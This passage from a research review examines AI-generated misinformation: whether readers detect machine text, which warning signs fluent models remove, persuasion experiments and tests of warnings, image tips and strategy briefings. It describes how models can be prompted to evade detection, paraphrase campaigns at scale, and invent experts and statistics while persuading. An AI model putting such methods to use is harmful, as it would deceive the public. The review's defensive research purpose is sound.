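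The other three did almost as well as before, though with less confidence. They used a wider range of clues, or clues other than word choice, such as whether an article's quotations sounded like real speech. This suggests that lessons based on lists of telltale words will go out of date fastest. Nonsense and repetition, the two clues that worked in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, are already of little use against fluent current models. Some people do write *delve* and *crucial*, and such words were a common reason the experts mistook human text for machine text.

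Published lists of the signs of machine text can also help people make that text harder to detect. When Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro their experts' guidebook, its articles fooled Expert 3 every time but still didn't fool the panel as a whole. Wang and colleagues told models how their output differed from human writing, for instance that people give more concrete names, numbers and places. This fully or partly closed the gap in more than half of cases, but the models still struggled with cultural detail and with varying their structure and length.

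Most people who use a model don't bother to disguise the result. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), raters were good at spotting machine-written survey answers because these were more polished and detailed than the rest. The paper attributes their success mainly to respondents not trying to hide their use of a model, and describes it as lasting "if only for the moment". Someone running an influence operation has a stronger reason to hide it than someone earning a few dollars from surveys.

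Nearly all of these measurements concern models from 2024 or earlier. Loth and colleagues used GPT-4o and older systems, the Czech experiment used GPT-4o, and the newest model in Russell and colleagues' tests was o1-pro. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures for untrained readers are more likely to be too high than too low.

Newer models still have recognisable habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked other AI models who had written them. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The judges were machines, so this doesn't show that people can see the same patterns, but it does mean the texts still contain patterns to learn. The judges also quoted the passages that had revealed a text's source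 and explained why. A trainer could perhaps use these explanations to give people up-to-date feedback, which would have been difficult with the older lists of words.

For most readers, the lesson worth teaching is that feeling confident a person wrote something is weak evidence that a person did. Anyone can learn this in fifteen minutes by taking a test with feedback and seeing their score, and the lesson won't go out of date when a new model appears. Training people to detect machine text well makes sense for a much smaller group, such as teachers, editors and forum moderators, who read a lot of one kind of text and have time to think about it. They would do better to judge in panels than alone, and to practise on the genre they read. Milička and colleagues say that educators could easily adapt their software for this training, but someone would first have to replace its GPT-4o excerpts,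 and replace them again after each major model release.

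## Which warning signs machine writing removes

Lessons on misinformation teach people to look for warning signs in the wording of a story, such as bad spelling or an outraged tone. They also teach people to check who published the story and whether anyone else reports the same thing. Someone spreading a false story can use a language model to remove the signs in the wording, but they can't make a real newspaper confirm it.

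| Sign that lessons teach | What fluent machine text does to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | Removes it | Models make fewer mistakes than people |
| Sensational or emotional wording | Can avoid it, at the writer's choice | A model writes in the tone its user requests |
| Manipulation techniques | Can avoid them, at the writer's choice | A false claim doesn't need them |
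| Unknown or imitated source | Leaves an unknown source untouched; improves an imitation | A model can copy a person's style but not their account or web address |
| No corroboration elsewhere | Leaves it untouched, unless the writer publishes fake corroboration too | One text adds no independent reports |
| Conflict with what the reader knows | Leaves it untouched | The writer can only choose subjects the reader knows less about |

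### Mistakes, tone and techniques

Mistakes are the warning sign that machine writing removes most completely. Even the older models in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments made fewer grammatical mistakes than people did. Errors may still be a reason for suspicion, but their absence no longer shows that anybody took care over the text. Someone who wants a post to look as if a neighbour wrote it can even ask the model to add a few mistakes.

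Emotional wording tends to stay when a machine rewrites a text, unless somebody takes it out. For *Human vs. Machine Deception*, Jaeger, Ibeneye and colleagues (2026) collected 500 articles that fact-checkers had labelled false or misleading. They had ChatGPT rewrite each one, keeping its claims and story but changing the sentences and vocabulary. Software could tell originals from rewrites with 93 to 96% accuracy, mainly from how difficult the words and sentences were and how varied the vocabulary was. The share of words expressing fear, anger and other emotions helped very little. The rewriting therefore left the tone about the same, and a reader trained to notice outrage should do about equally well with either version. The study was small, though, and the instruction to keep the original story may have preserved the tone as well.

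A model will also drop the tone when asked. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, took the main claims of real articles, more than half of them propaganda, and had three models write them up both as propaganda and as ordinary articles. Their software, trained on human propaganda, flagged 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda and none of its ordinary articles. But it flagged 14% of the ordinary articles by Meta's Llama 3.1 and about 25% of those by Mistral Small 3.

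When GPT-4o did write propaganda, it appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists, and to patriotic or group feeling about three times as often. These figures are rough because the software could mistake a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake for a patriotic appeal. The researchers had also explicitly asked for propaganda, so the result mostly reflects how a model writes when given that instruction.

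Models also seem to use the techniques when asked to be more persuasive. Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025), in *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, gave five chatbots 19 one-sided news articles from before ChatGPT's release and asked for stronger, more compelling versions. On average, all five used techniques more often than the human writers had, mainly loaded language, appeals to fear and references to authorities, but they used a narrower range and tended to drop name-calling. These results are preliminary and come from a single annotator. If they hold up, a lesson about emotional language will be more useful against machine-written propaganda than a lesson about personal attacks.

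Media literacy lessons often tell people to be wary of a story that names no source, but the chatbots' versions cited more authorities as sources than the originals did.

Persuasive techniques are common in existing misinformation. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used GPT-4o to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, from 2019 to April 2024. About 65% of the claims appealed to emotion, about 65% invoked an authority and 30% appealed to fear. But they didn't count these strategies in ordinary accurate news, so the figures can't show how well the strategies separate true from false.

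### Signs outside the text

An unfamiliar website is still a warning sign, even when the story on it is well written. Imitation is more of a problem, because people partly recognise a public figure by how they talk. In *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, Dolan (2026) reports on an experiment in which people found AI-written answers to political debate questions more authentic and more relevant than the politicians' own. A reader who asks whether a statement sounds like the politician may therefore accept an invented one, but asking where the politician said it still works.

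Checking other sources also still works against a single machine-written text. A machine-written story about the water meters has no more support elsewhere than a human-written one would, and a search will mislead readers only if someone has published fake support too.

Writers can't change what a reader already knows, but they can choose subjects the reader knows little about. A woman who borrowed a book from her library this morning won't believe an article saying it closed last month, however well written. She probably knows too little about a foreign central bank to reject a false story about it. Writers can also hide one falsehood among facts. In an article from the University of Oslo, Alvestad suggests that wholly invented news may not have much influence, and that stories mixing true and false information are the bigger problem. People wrote such stories long before language models,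 so this way around a reader's knowledge isn't new.

### Are machine-written falsehoods more believable?

Language models could make misinformation more effective by writing it better, producing more of it, or tailoring it to the reader. Most experiments have tested whether they write it better, by comparing belief in machine-written and human-written falsehoods.

In 2023, Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people in five English-speaking countries whether tweets were true or false. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, people recognised false tweets slightly better when real users had written them (a score of 0.92) than when GPT-3 had (0.89). The difference was statistically reliable, but most people recognised both kinds as false.

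The other result comes from Goldstein and colleagues' 2024 experiment on propaganda, which involved 8,221 Americans and six articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, according to *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In the figures Jose and colleagues quote, 24.4% of a control group agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 43.5% of people who read GPT-3's versions. That is a large effect, though without human help GPT-3's versions were still slightly less persuasive than the real propaganda.

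Later comparisons haven't found a consistent advantage for machines. The Decoder's *Users can't tell the difference between AI-generated and human fake news* describes an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated fake news as slightly less accurate than human-written fake news. About 12% were willing to share each kind.

The largest comparison is *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026). In May and June 2025, the researchers surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries about the war in Ukraine. They collected real stories from news outlets, and either took false ones from known misinformation sources or made them up to fit recurring narratives. GPT-4o then wrote its own version of each item from the headline. Each participant judged four human-written items and four by GPT-4o, half of each real and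 half false, without knowing who had written them.

People rated 57% of the real headlines and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real, a difference of 23 percentage points. They gave that rating to 47% of the AI-written headlines and 44% of the human-written ones, a difference of three points. In signal detection terms, the rates for real and false headlines imply a d′ of about 0.6, which means people were poor at telling them apart, with a slight bias towards doubt.

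The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, reveal more about what the machine's writing did:

| Countries | Written by | Real items | False items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordering Russia or Ukraine | People | 2.54 | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| Bordering Russia or Ukraine | GPT-4o | 2.63 | 2.13 | 0.50 |
| Others | People | 2.57 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Others | GPT-4o | 2.64 | 2.19 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's versions of both real and false stories were a little more believable than the human ones. Readers were no worse at telling real from false, which suggests that they were relying mostly on what the stories claimed rather than on how well they were written.

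This study is better evidence about ordinary news items than about machine writing at its best. GPT-4o expanded headlines that people had supplied, so it could not substitute a more plausible false claim. Local experts then translated every item from English, which may have removed some of the difference in style between the human and AI versions. The AI versions also came with synthetic images, while the human ones mostly had news photographs, so the three-point difference may not come from the text at all. All 24 items were about one war, on which many Europeans already had firm views.

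Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can invent better falsehoods of its own. They had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events, and a second model rated their believability on a seven-point scale while simulating 100 American survey respondents. Claims from a simple request scored 2.68, and claims written with a guide to the strategies of real misinformation scored 2.94. Falsehoods that had circulated about the same events scored 3.13.

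Results from simulated readers are weak evidence of how real readers respond. The circulating claims also had an advantage because they had spread widely enough for fact-checkers to notice, while thousands of duller falsehoods presumably had not. But a propagandist with a language model can gain a similar advantage by posting many versions and keeping the ones that spread.

Knowing that a machine wrote a text doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a biased article, written by ChatGPT, which claimed that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article influenced readers both when the byline named a person and when it named ChatGPT.

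None of these comparisons used a model from 2026, but polish alone probably still doesn't make a large difference, given how little it mattered in 27 countries.

### Easy reading mistaken for truth

Polish probably matters because people tend to mistake the feeling that something is easy to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign that it is true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements printed in black or yellow on a white background. They judged the black statements, which were easy to read, true more often than chance would predict, whether or not they were true. For the yellow statements, which were hard to read, their answers stayed at chance.

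*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that people learn from experience that true information tends to be easier to process, so they come to treat ease as a clue that something is true. A repeated sentence also seems truer because it is easier to read the second time.

In four experiments reported in *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read*, readers found GPT-4o's persuasive messages easier to read, more truthful and more likeable than ordinary people's. The advantage remained when the researchers matched the two sets of messages for reading difficulty and arguments. Czech readers in a study by Milička and colleagues also usually found the machine-written excerpt easier to read.

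Standard readability formulas, which are based on things like word and sentence length, often rate machine writing as harder to read. By these measures, the human messages in the GPT-4o experiments were easier. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) also found machine-written explanations harder, though Jaeger and colleagues found ChatGPT's rewrites of fake news simpler than the originals. Machine writing may feel easy because it is predictable. People constantly guess what comes next as they read, and a language model writes by choosing likely continuations.

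But the benefit was over lay writers, and the people who write news stories and successful hoaxes have more practice. Polish should help most when a person would have written something clumsy, such as a foreign operative's post in poor English, and less when the alternative is a competent tabloid story. This would explain why fluency has clear effects in the laboratory while the European survey found a difference of only a few hundredths of a point.

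Ease of reading may also matter less when readers have other grounds for judging a text. In two experiments reported in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, participants had to think of either two or six reasons why a headline might be true or false. Finding six felt harder, but it didn't reliably change how credible the headlines seemed. This is only modest evidence, because the experiments tested the ease of finding reasons rather than the ease of reading, and they had only 263 participants in total. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats fluent language as only part of what persuades people, alongside apparent expertise, emotion and the quality of the argument.

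*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) makes the strongest claim that fluency misleads readers. Its 81 participants rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true text 5.78, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The paper calls this a "Fluency Trap", but the participants may not have known the subject, in which case they would have had trouble with a badly written falsehood too.

Better machine-written text mainly weakens the warning signs readers are taught to look for in mistakes and tone. Readers who rely on the source, or on what other outlets report, lose very little.

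### More text

Posting at high volume works differently, because each post can pass inspection on its own. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* tested this with copied messages from two real campaigns, #StopTheSteal (about the 2020 American election) and #Plandemic (about COVID-19). GPT-3.5 reworded the messages, varying the vocabulary but keeping the meaning.

In one experiment, 1,200 Americans saw posts that repeated false claims in different words, posts that repeated them in identical words, or unrelated posts. The reworded posts made people think more of the public agreed with the claims, particularly people who hadn't come across the story before. They also made participants more willing to share the messages and, among Republicans, increased belief in the claims. Identical posts had weaker effects. The main comparisons were with the unrelated posts, so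 it is less clear how much the rewording itself added.

Lessons on manipulation techniques hardly address this threat. A hundred calm posts, each saying in its own words that the election was stolen, contain no more techniques than a single post does. Teaching people to look for corroboration could help, but they would have to learn to count independent reports rather than voices that agree. That is hard because a reader usually can't see that one operation runs all hundred accounts. Platforms can see when accounts were created and how they behave together, so they are better placed to notice the connection.

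### Text fitted to the reader

The worry that a model could use personal data to write each voter the message most likely to persuade them goes beyond the evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people held short debates with either a person or GPT-4. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. But the comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and a human debater, so the result combines the effect of the data with GPT-4's general skill at arguing.

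In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

Conversation increased persuasion much more than personal data did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by about seven points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by about ten, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5, a conversation moved opinion 52% more than a message. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. A conversation also adapts to the reader, who can raise an objection and get an answer.

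Models can also be more persuasive than professional campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In the first, conversations with the models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the videos lasted a minute at most, while people in the chats typically exchanged seven turns and read about 600 words. Few people would spend that long talking to a campaign's chatbot outside a paid survey.

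The way the models persuade is a problem for existing lessons. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive of eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, while appealing to the other person's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage for supplying information, and telling GPT-4.1 to use information backfired, so the best strategy depends on the model.

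*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that about 94% of readers assumed a person had written the message they read, and that readers thought the machine's messages came from better-informed writers than the human messages did. The machine's messages seemed to persuade through facts, logical argument and a dispassionate tone, so a reader watching for outrage and scapegoating would find nothing wrong with them.

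The claims may still be false. When instructed to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under others. At 62%, nine or ten of 25 claims would be wrong. Someone who knew how to check a claim could catch any one of them, but is unlikely to look up 25 in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation.

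Distrusting the chatbot as a whole is easier, but it can also make people less receptive to accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28%, so people who saw the message held on to more of their false beliefs.

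## Tests of interventions against machine-written falsehoods

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that either trained people and then had them judge falsehoods written by humans, or showed machine-written text to people who had no training. Since 2025, a few research groups have combined the two by training people and then showing them false or misleading material from an AI system. Some groups warned people about AI itself, while others taught them about flaws in AI-made pictures or the persuasion strategies used in false claims.

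### Warning people about AI

Spearing and colleagues found that an article claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone swayed readers whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT. They also tested whether a warning would protect people. Their two experiments included 1,223 Americans in total. The researchers chose this subject, known as trickle-down economics, because people in a pilot study had heard of it but had no detailed knowledge or firm opinion. For the first experiment, they asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case, merged two of its answers and tidied the result, as a propagandist might.

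One group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases from their training data and can't tell accurate from inaccurate information. Another group read praise of AI systems. After the article, a third group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A control group read about a retiring radio host. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trusting AI-generated content, from 0 to 10.

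The warning lowered trust in AI-generated content, but people who had read it agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who hadn't. The praise and the disclaimer changed neither trust nor agreement.

For the second experiment's article, ChatGPT invented experts, statistics and quotations to support trickle-down economics, and the researchers kept the seven statements that a pilot group found most persuasive. One claimed that research by a Professor Michael Roberts, presented at an international conference, had found that tax incentives for technology startups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The professor, the conference and the figure were made up. The improved warning, 301 words long, said that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts.

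Some participants got a debunking after the article instead. In 77 words it told them that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and that critics say the policy mostly benefits the wealthy without creating many jobs. Another group got both the warning and the debunking. The published test statistics give a rough measure of how far the article still moved each group away from the control group:

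| What people read besides the article | Effect of the article on agreement, in standard deviations | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 100% |
| Warning about AI beforehand | 0.60 | 70% |
| Debunking afterwards | 0.48 | 57% |
| Both | 0.20 | 24% |

The warning probably reduced the article's influence a little, the debunking somewhat more, and the two together clearly more than either alone. The debunking's effect was statistically significant and the warning's was not (p = .07), but the difference between them was well within chance (p = .41). With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would have detected an effect as small as the warning's less than half the time. Spearing and colleagues report that only the combination eliminated the article's influence, meaning that they couldn't statistically distinguish the people who got both from the control group.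 On average, about a quarter of the influence remained.

The debunking also reached every reader within minutes of the article, which real debunkings seldom do. But a language model can help prepare defences in advance, and Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had one write prebunking material against election rumours.

In a follow-up study, *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or an AI-generated one about the supposed dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before the misleading article, some read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, some got the explanation plus an educational activity (active inoculation), and the rest got no preparation. Both kinds of inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information and, this time, also weakened the article's effect on beliefs about sunscreen. The active version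 weakened that effect more, but neither removed it.

This result fits the earlier experiments better than it seems to. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the longer warning had an effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant, so a modest real effect would explain both results. The advantage of the active version also agrees with inoculation theory, which the earlier comparisons of games and videos did not clearly support. But each group had only about 100 people, so the result needs to be replicated.

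### Warnings and accurate news

Neither study shows how a warning affects belief in accurate text, because every article about taxes or sunscreen that the trained readers saw was misleading.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed 897 Canadian adults short explainer videos on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, either to create political disinformation or to make art. Participants then judged genuine online news and AI-generated fakes. After the videos they called more of the news false, but a signal detection analysis showed no improvement in telling the genuine from the fake. Participants already leaned slightly towards judging news false.

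The videos gave no advice on how to recognise a fake, and Tulin and colleagues describe them as forewarnings like those often found in news reports about AI. The result suggests that a public campaign of such warnings alone would not change how well people recognise fakes.

A larger body of evidence supports a more hopeful view. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium, pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), the panel found that corrective information given before exposure was the most consistently effective countermeasure against AI-generated misinformation. Labels marking content as AI-generated or misleading had much more variable effects. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026), Valenzuela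 and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, put the benefit of advance information at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. They use "advance information" to mean brief explanations of how AI systems generate content, reminders that the systems make mistakes, and prompts to think about accuracy.

These numbers are closer to Spearing and colleagues' than the conclusions are. The second experiment's warning reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, which is within the panel's range, though the first experiment's reduction was close to zero. The disagreement is largely about whether an effect of that size counts as a success. Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that a small effect becomes substantial across hundreds of millions of users. However, their figure measures how far people's belief in misinformation fell, and Tulin and colleagues' participants would also have scored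 well on that measure. The argument would be more convincing if the figure measured discernment.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka also write that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth. The survey in 27 European countries doesn't support this, at least for news about the war in Ukraine, where GPT-4o's false stories scored well below real ones. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that people may behave differently in controlled experiments than when scrolling a feed.

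### Why distrust of AI protects so little

People in the first tax experiment came to trust AI less but believed an article by ChatGPT just as much as before. Spearing and colleagues think the most likely reason is that readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument. A reader who is wary of the article but can't find a flaw in it still has the argument in mind when asked about tax cuts. This would also explain why the warning worked better alongside a debunking, which supplied some of the missing knowledge. Other possibilities they mention include readers feeling sure that they would notice anything false, or finding the article easy to read and in line with what they already thought.

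If lack of knowledge is the problem, a warning about the source should help most on subjects that people know moderately well. On tax policy, an economist doesn't need the warning, and someone who has never thought about the subject can't make much use of it. Someone in between may be able to think of an objection but not bother until warned that the source is doubtful. Spearing and colleagues suggest this, but they tested only one subject.

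The warning was also easier to apply in the laboratory than in ordinary reading, because the byline named ChatGPT and the instructions named it twice more in bold. A site like DC Weekly puts an invented journalist's name on the article, or no name, so readers have to work out for themselves whether a machine wrote it before the warning can help.

Suppose that a warning removes 30% of the influence of any text the reader takes to be machine-written, which is roughly the second experiment's estimate, and that readers judge authorship correctly 59% of the time for both human and machine texts. Readers will then discount 59% of machine texts and, by mistake, 41% of human ones, so machine-written text loses about 18% of its influence on average and human text about 12%. The warning therefore mostly makes people harder to persuade in general. Even this small difference depends on readers considering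 who wrote the text, and people tend to assume a human author when nobody raises the possibility of a machine.

Labels could show readers that a text is machine-written, but only where the publisher or platform applies them, and people running a covert campaign have good reason not to. Labels can also mislead readers about accuracy, as any judgement based on authorship can. Spearing and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate whether or not the headlines were true. Readers would therefore believe an honest newspaper less if it disclosed its use of AI, while a campaign that hid its use would lose no credibility.

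### Teaching people to see flaws in pictures

AI-generated images can contain visible flaws that a lesson can teach people to spot. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, compared three groups totaling 1,012 Americans. One group learned three signs of an AI-generated image: odd details such as extra fingers, garbled lettering, and a sharp subject against a blurred background. Another read general advice adapted from Facebook's tips, such as being wary of emotional language, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated 20 true headlines paired with real photographs and 20 false ones paired with AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

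| | No tips | General tips | Tips on AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in false headlines | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Average belief in true headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Discrimination (median d′) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Median time per headline | 10.3 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |

The general tips made people more suspicious of everything and no better at judging. The specific tips made people just as suspicious of true headlines but did improve discrimination, and people who had read them spent longer on each headline, presumably inspecting the picture. Discrimination was still poor, with a d′ of 0.40, which corresponds to an AUC of about 61%, against 57% without any tips. Only half of the AI-generated images contained one of the flaws that the tips described, so for the other half participants were looking for flaws that weren't there.

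Geissler and colleagues compared five ways of teaching people about such flaws. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112. Some participants read five written hints, on bodies, unnatural polish, objects that couldn't work, physics and cultural oddities. Others got the same hints with pictures, such as a floating saucer and a man whose reflection holds his toothbrush in the wrong hand. A third group played a game with these pictures, with a timer and points for clicking on the error. The other two groups got no hints. One judged ten images and learned after each whether they were right, and the other read how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them AI-generated. The d′ values below are rough because they come from group averages.

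| Training | AI images recognised | Real images recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 1.3 |
| Written hints | 69% | 83% | 1.4 |
| Hints with pictures | 74% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 1.3 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 1.3 |
| How image generators work | 64% | 84% | 1.4 |

Only the written hints and the illustrated hints significantly improved recognition of AI images. The illustrated hints gave the best result, a 13-point gain. Recognition of real images was four points lower in this group than in the control group, and a statistical test that allowed for a drop of up to nine points was inconclusive. The data therefore don't quite support Geissler and colleagues' claim that the gain came without any loss of trust in real images. Going by the figures in the table, part of the gain comes from sharper judgement and part from answering "fake" more readily.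 Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than the people who had received no training.

The results for the game and the feedback are surprising. According to inoculation theory, the game should have worked better than the most successful version, because it used the same pictures and hints but made people find the errors themselves. Feedback alone had helped Czech readers with machine-written text, although they had 17 rounds to learn from and these participants had ten. Perhaps players took in less of the hint because they had half a minute per picture and a score to watch.

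The evidence on video is more limited. *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) compared active inoculation, passive inoculation and none against political deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered recordings of politicians. *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* (Zhang, 2026) reports that priming people to watch out for deepfakes helps them question the videos. This is useful only if people don't also start questioning genuine videos. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu cite other studies in which learning the characteristics of deepfakes didn't improve detection.

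Image lessons also go out of date, much like lists of words that chatbots overuse. Geissler and colleagues made some of their pictures with DALL-E 3, and Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu noted in 2025 that some generators could already produce readable lettering. Guo and colleagues also paired every false headline with an AI-generated image and every true one with a real photograph. In that setting, people can identify a falsehood by spotting an AI image, but that won't work once newspapers illustrate true stories with generated pictures.

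Machine-written text has no visible giveaway like the extra fingers in some AI-generated images. Readers cannot tell from the text alone that an expert it cites, such as Professor Roberts, is invented. But they can see how the text tries to persuade them, which is the reason for teaching people to recognize persuasion strategies.

### Briefing people on how misinformation persuades

Guo and colleagues, who labelled the strategies in more than 200,000 fact-checked claims, turned their findings into a briefing and tested it on 749 American adults in July 2026. The briefing described 13 groups of strategies, how common each is in misinformation and which tend to appear together. Conspiracy theories, for example, often come with invented information and appeals to fear. Participants practised marking the strategies in three claims and received feedback.

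The full version ended with a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how someone communicates a claim and doesn't make the claim false. The reminder is necessary because the categories are broad. At least one of the 13 strategies appears in over 99.9% of the fact-checked claims, and appeals to authority or emotion must be common in accurate news too.

Participants were in one of five groups, which received the full briefing, the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt, or nothing. Each participant then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7, explained every rating in their own words, and said how familiar they had been with the topic. Each person saw 13 false claims, all written by GPT-4o, and seven true claims about the same events from news outlets and official sources. The claims were typically under 20 words long.

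In the main result, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after the full briefing than with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.15, p = .39). The experiment had about 150 people in each group, and reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 700 per group.

The other measure that Guo and colleagues planned in advance, the AUC, rose from 76% to 80%, which was just significant (p = .047) before any correction for the number of tests. The formula linking the two measures converts this to a rise in d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2. A reader with no leaning towards "true" or "false" would then judge about 72% of claims correctly instead of about 69%, or one more in every 30.

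The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on topics that people said they hadn't known about, compared with 0.04 points for familiar topics (p = .0004 for the difference). Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so the signs in the briefing help them more. This is plausible, and people most need help with unfamiliar claims. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have affected their answers. The estimate for unfamiliar topics is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80.

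The accuracy prompt had almost no effect when the topic was unfamiliar (0.07 points), which makes sense because such a reminder can only help readers use what they already know.

Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 out of 7 in all five groups, so the small gain came from people believing the false claims less. By contrast, a general rise in suspicion followed the image tips and the videos about AI. People who learned the strategies without the reminder didn't become more doubtful of true claims either, so the experiment doesn't show that people needed the reminder to avoid such doubt.

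Two other details suggest caution. About 15% of the people who got one of the two strategy briefings dropped out, mostly while reading it, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated. Few of them visibly used what they had learned. After the full briefing, 4.1% of their explanations for false claims named one of the strategies, compared with 1.3% without a briefing.

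The experiment also compared machine-written false claims with true claims taken from published human sources. Someone who could recognise GPT-4o's style could therefore have scored well without knowing anything about persuasion or the events. People are bad at recognising machine-written text from 17 words, so this probably made little difference. But because none of the true claims were machine-written, the experiment can't show how the briefing would affect belief in accurate machine-written claims.

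### The same briefing for a language model

Guo and colleagues first tried the briefing on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which rated 280 claims while simulating 50 American survey respondents. The claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't know whether they were true. On the seven-point scale the briefing widened the model's gap between true and false claims by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain for people. Much of that contrast comes from where the two started:

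| | AUC without briefing | AUC with full briefing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 80% | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 81% | 0.7 → 1.3 |

The people had lived through the events, or at least the months in which they happened. Without a briefing, they judged the claims better than the model did, but with one, the model matched them. The procedure may also have helped the model, which had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, whereas people could read the briefing and then forget about it. People who made the same check on every claim might gain more, but few readers would do that outside an experiment.

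The reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood mattered more for machines than for people, and most for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the strategies alone, this model became worse at separating true from false, because its belief in true claims fell while its belief in false ones didn't. Adding the reminder reversed this and produced its best result. GPT-4o-mini ranked the claims about equally well with and without the reminder, but spread its ratings further apart with it. So a briefing on manipulation can make models, like people, more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false.

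Knowledge of the strategies also made GPT-4o's own falsehoods somewhat more believable to simulated readers, but briefing those readers more than cancelled the gain. Guo and colleagues didn't repeat this test with people because they didn't want to show them large amounts of deliberately persuasive falsehood. They share the briefing and the labelled claims only on request. The briefing had much less effect on people than on the models, so we can't tell from this test whether the defence would outweigh the attack for human readers.

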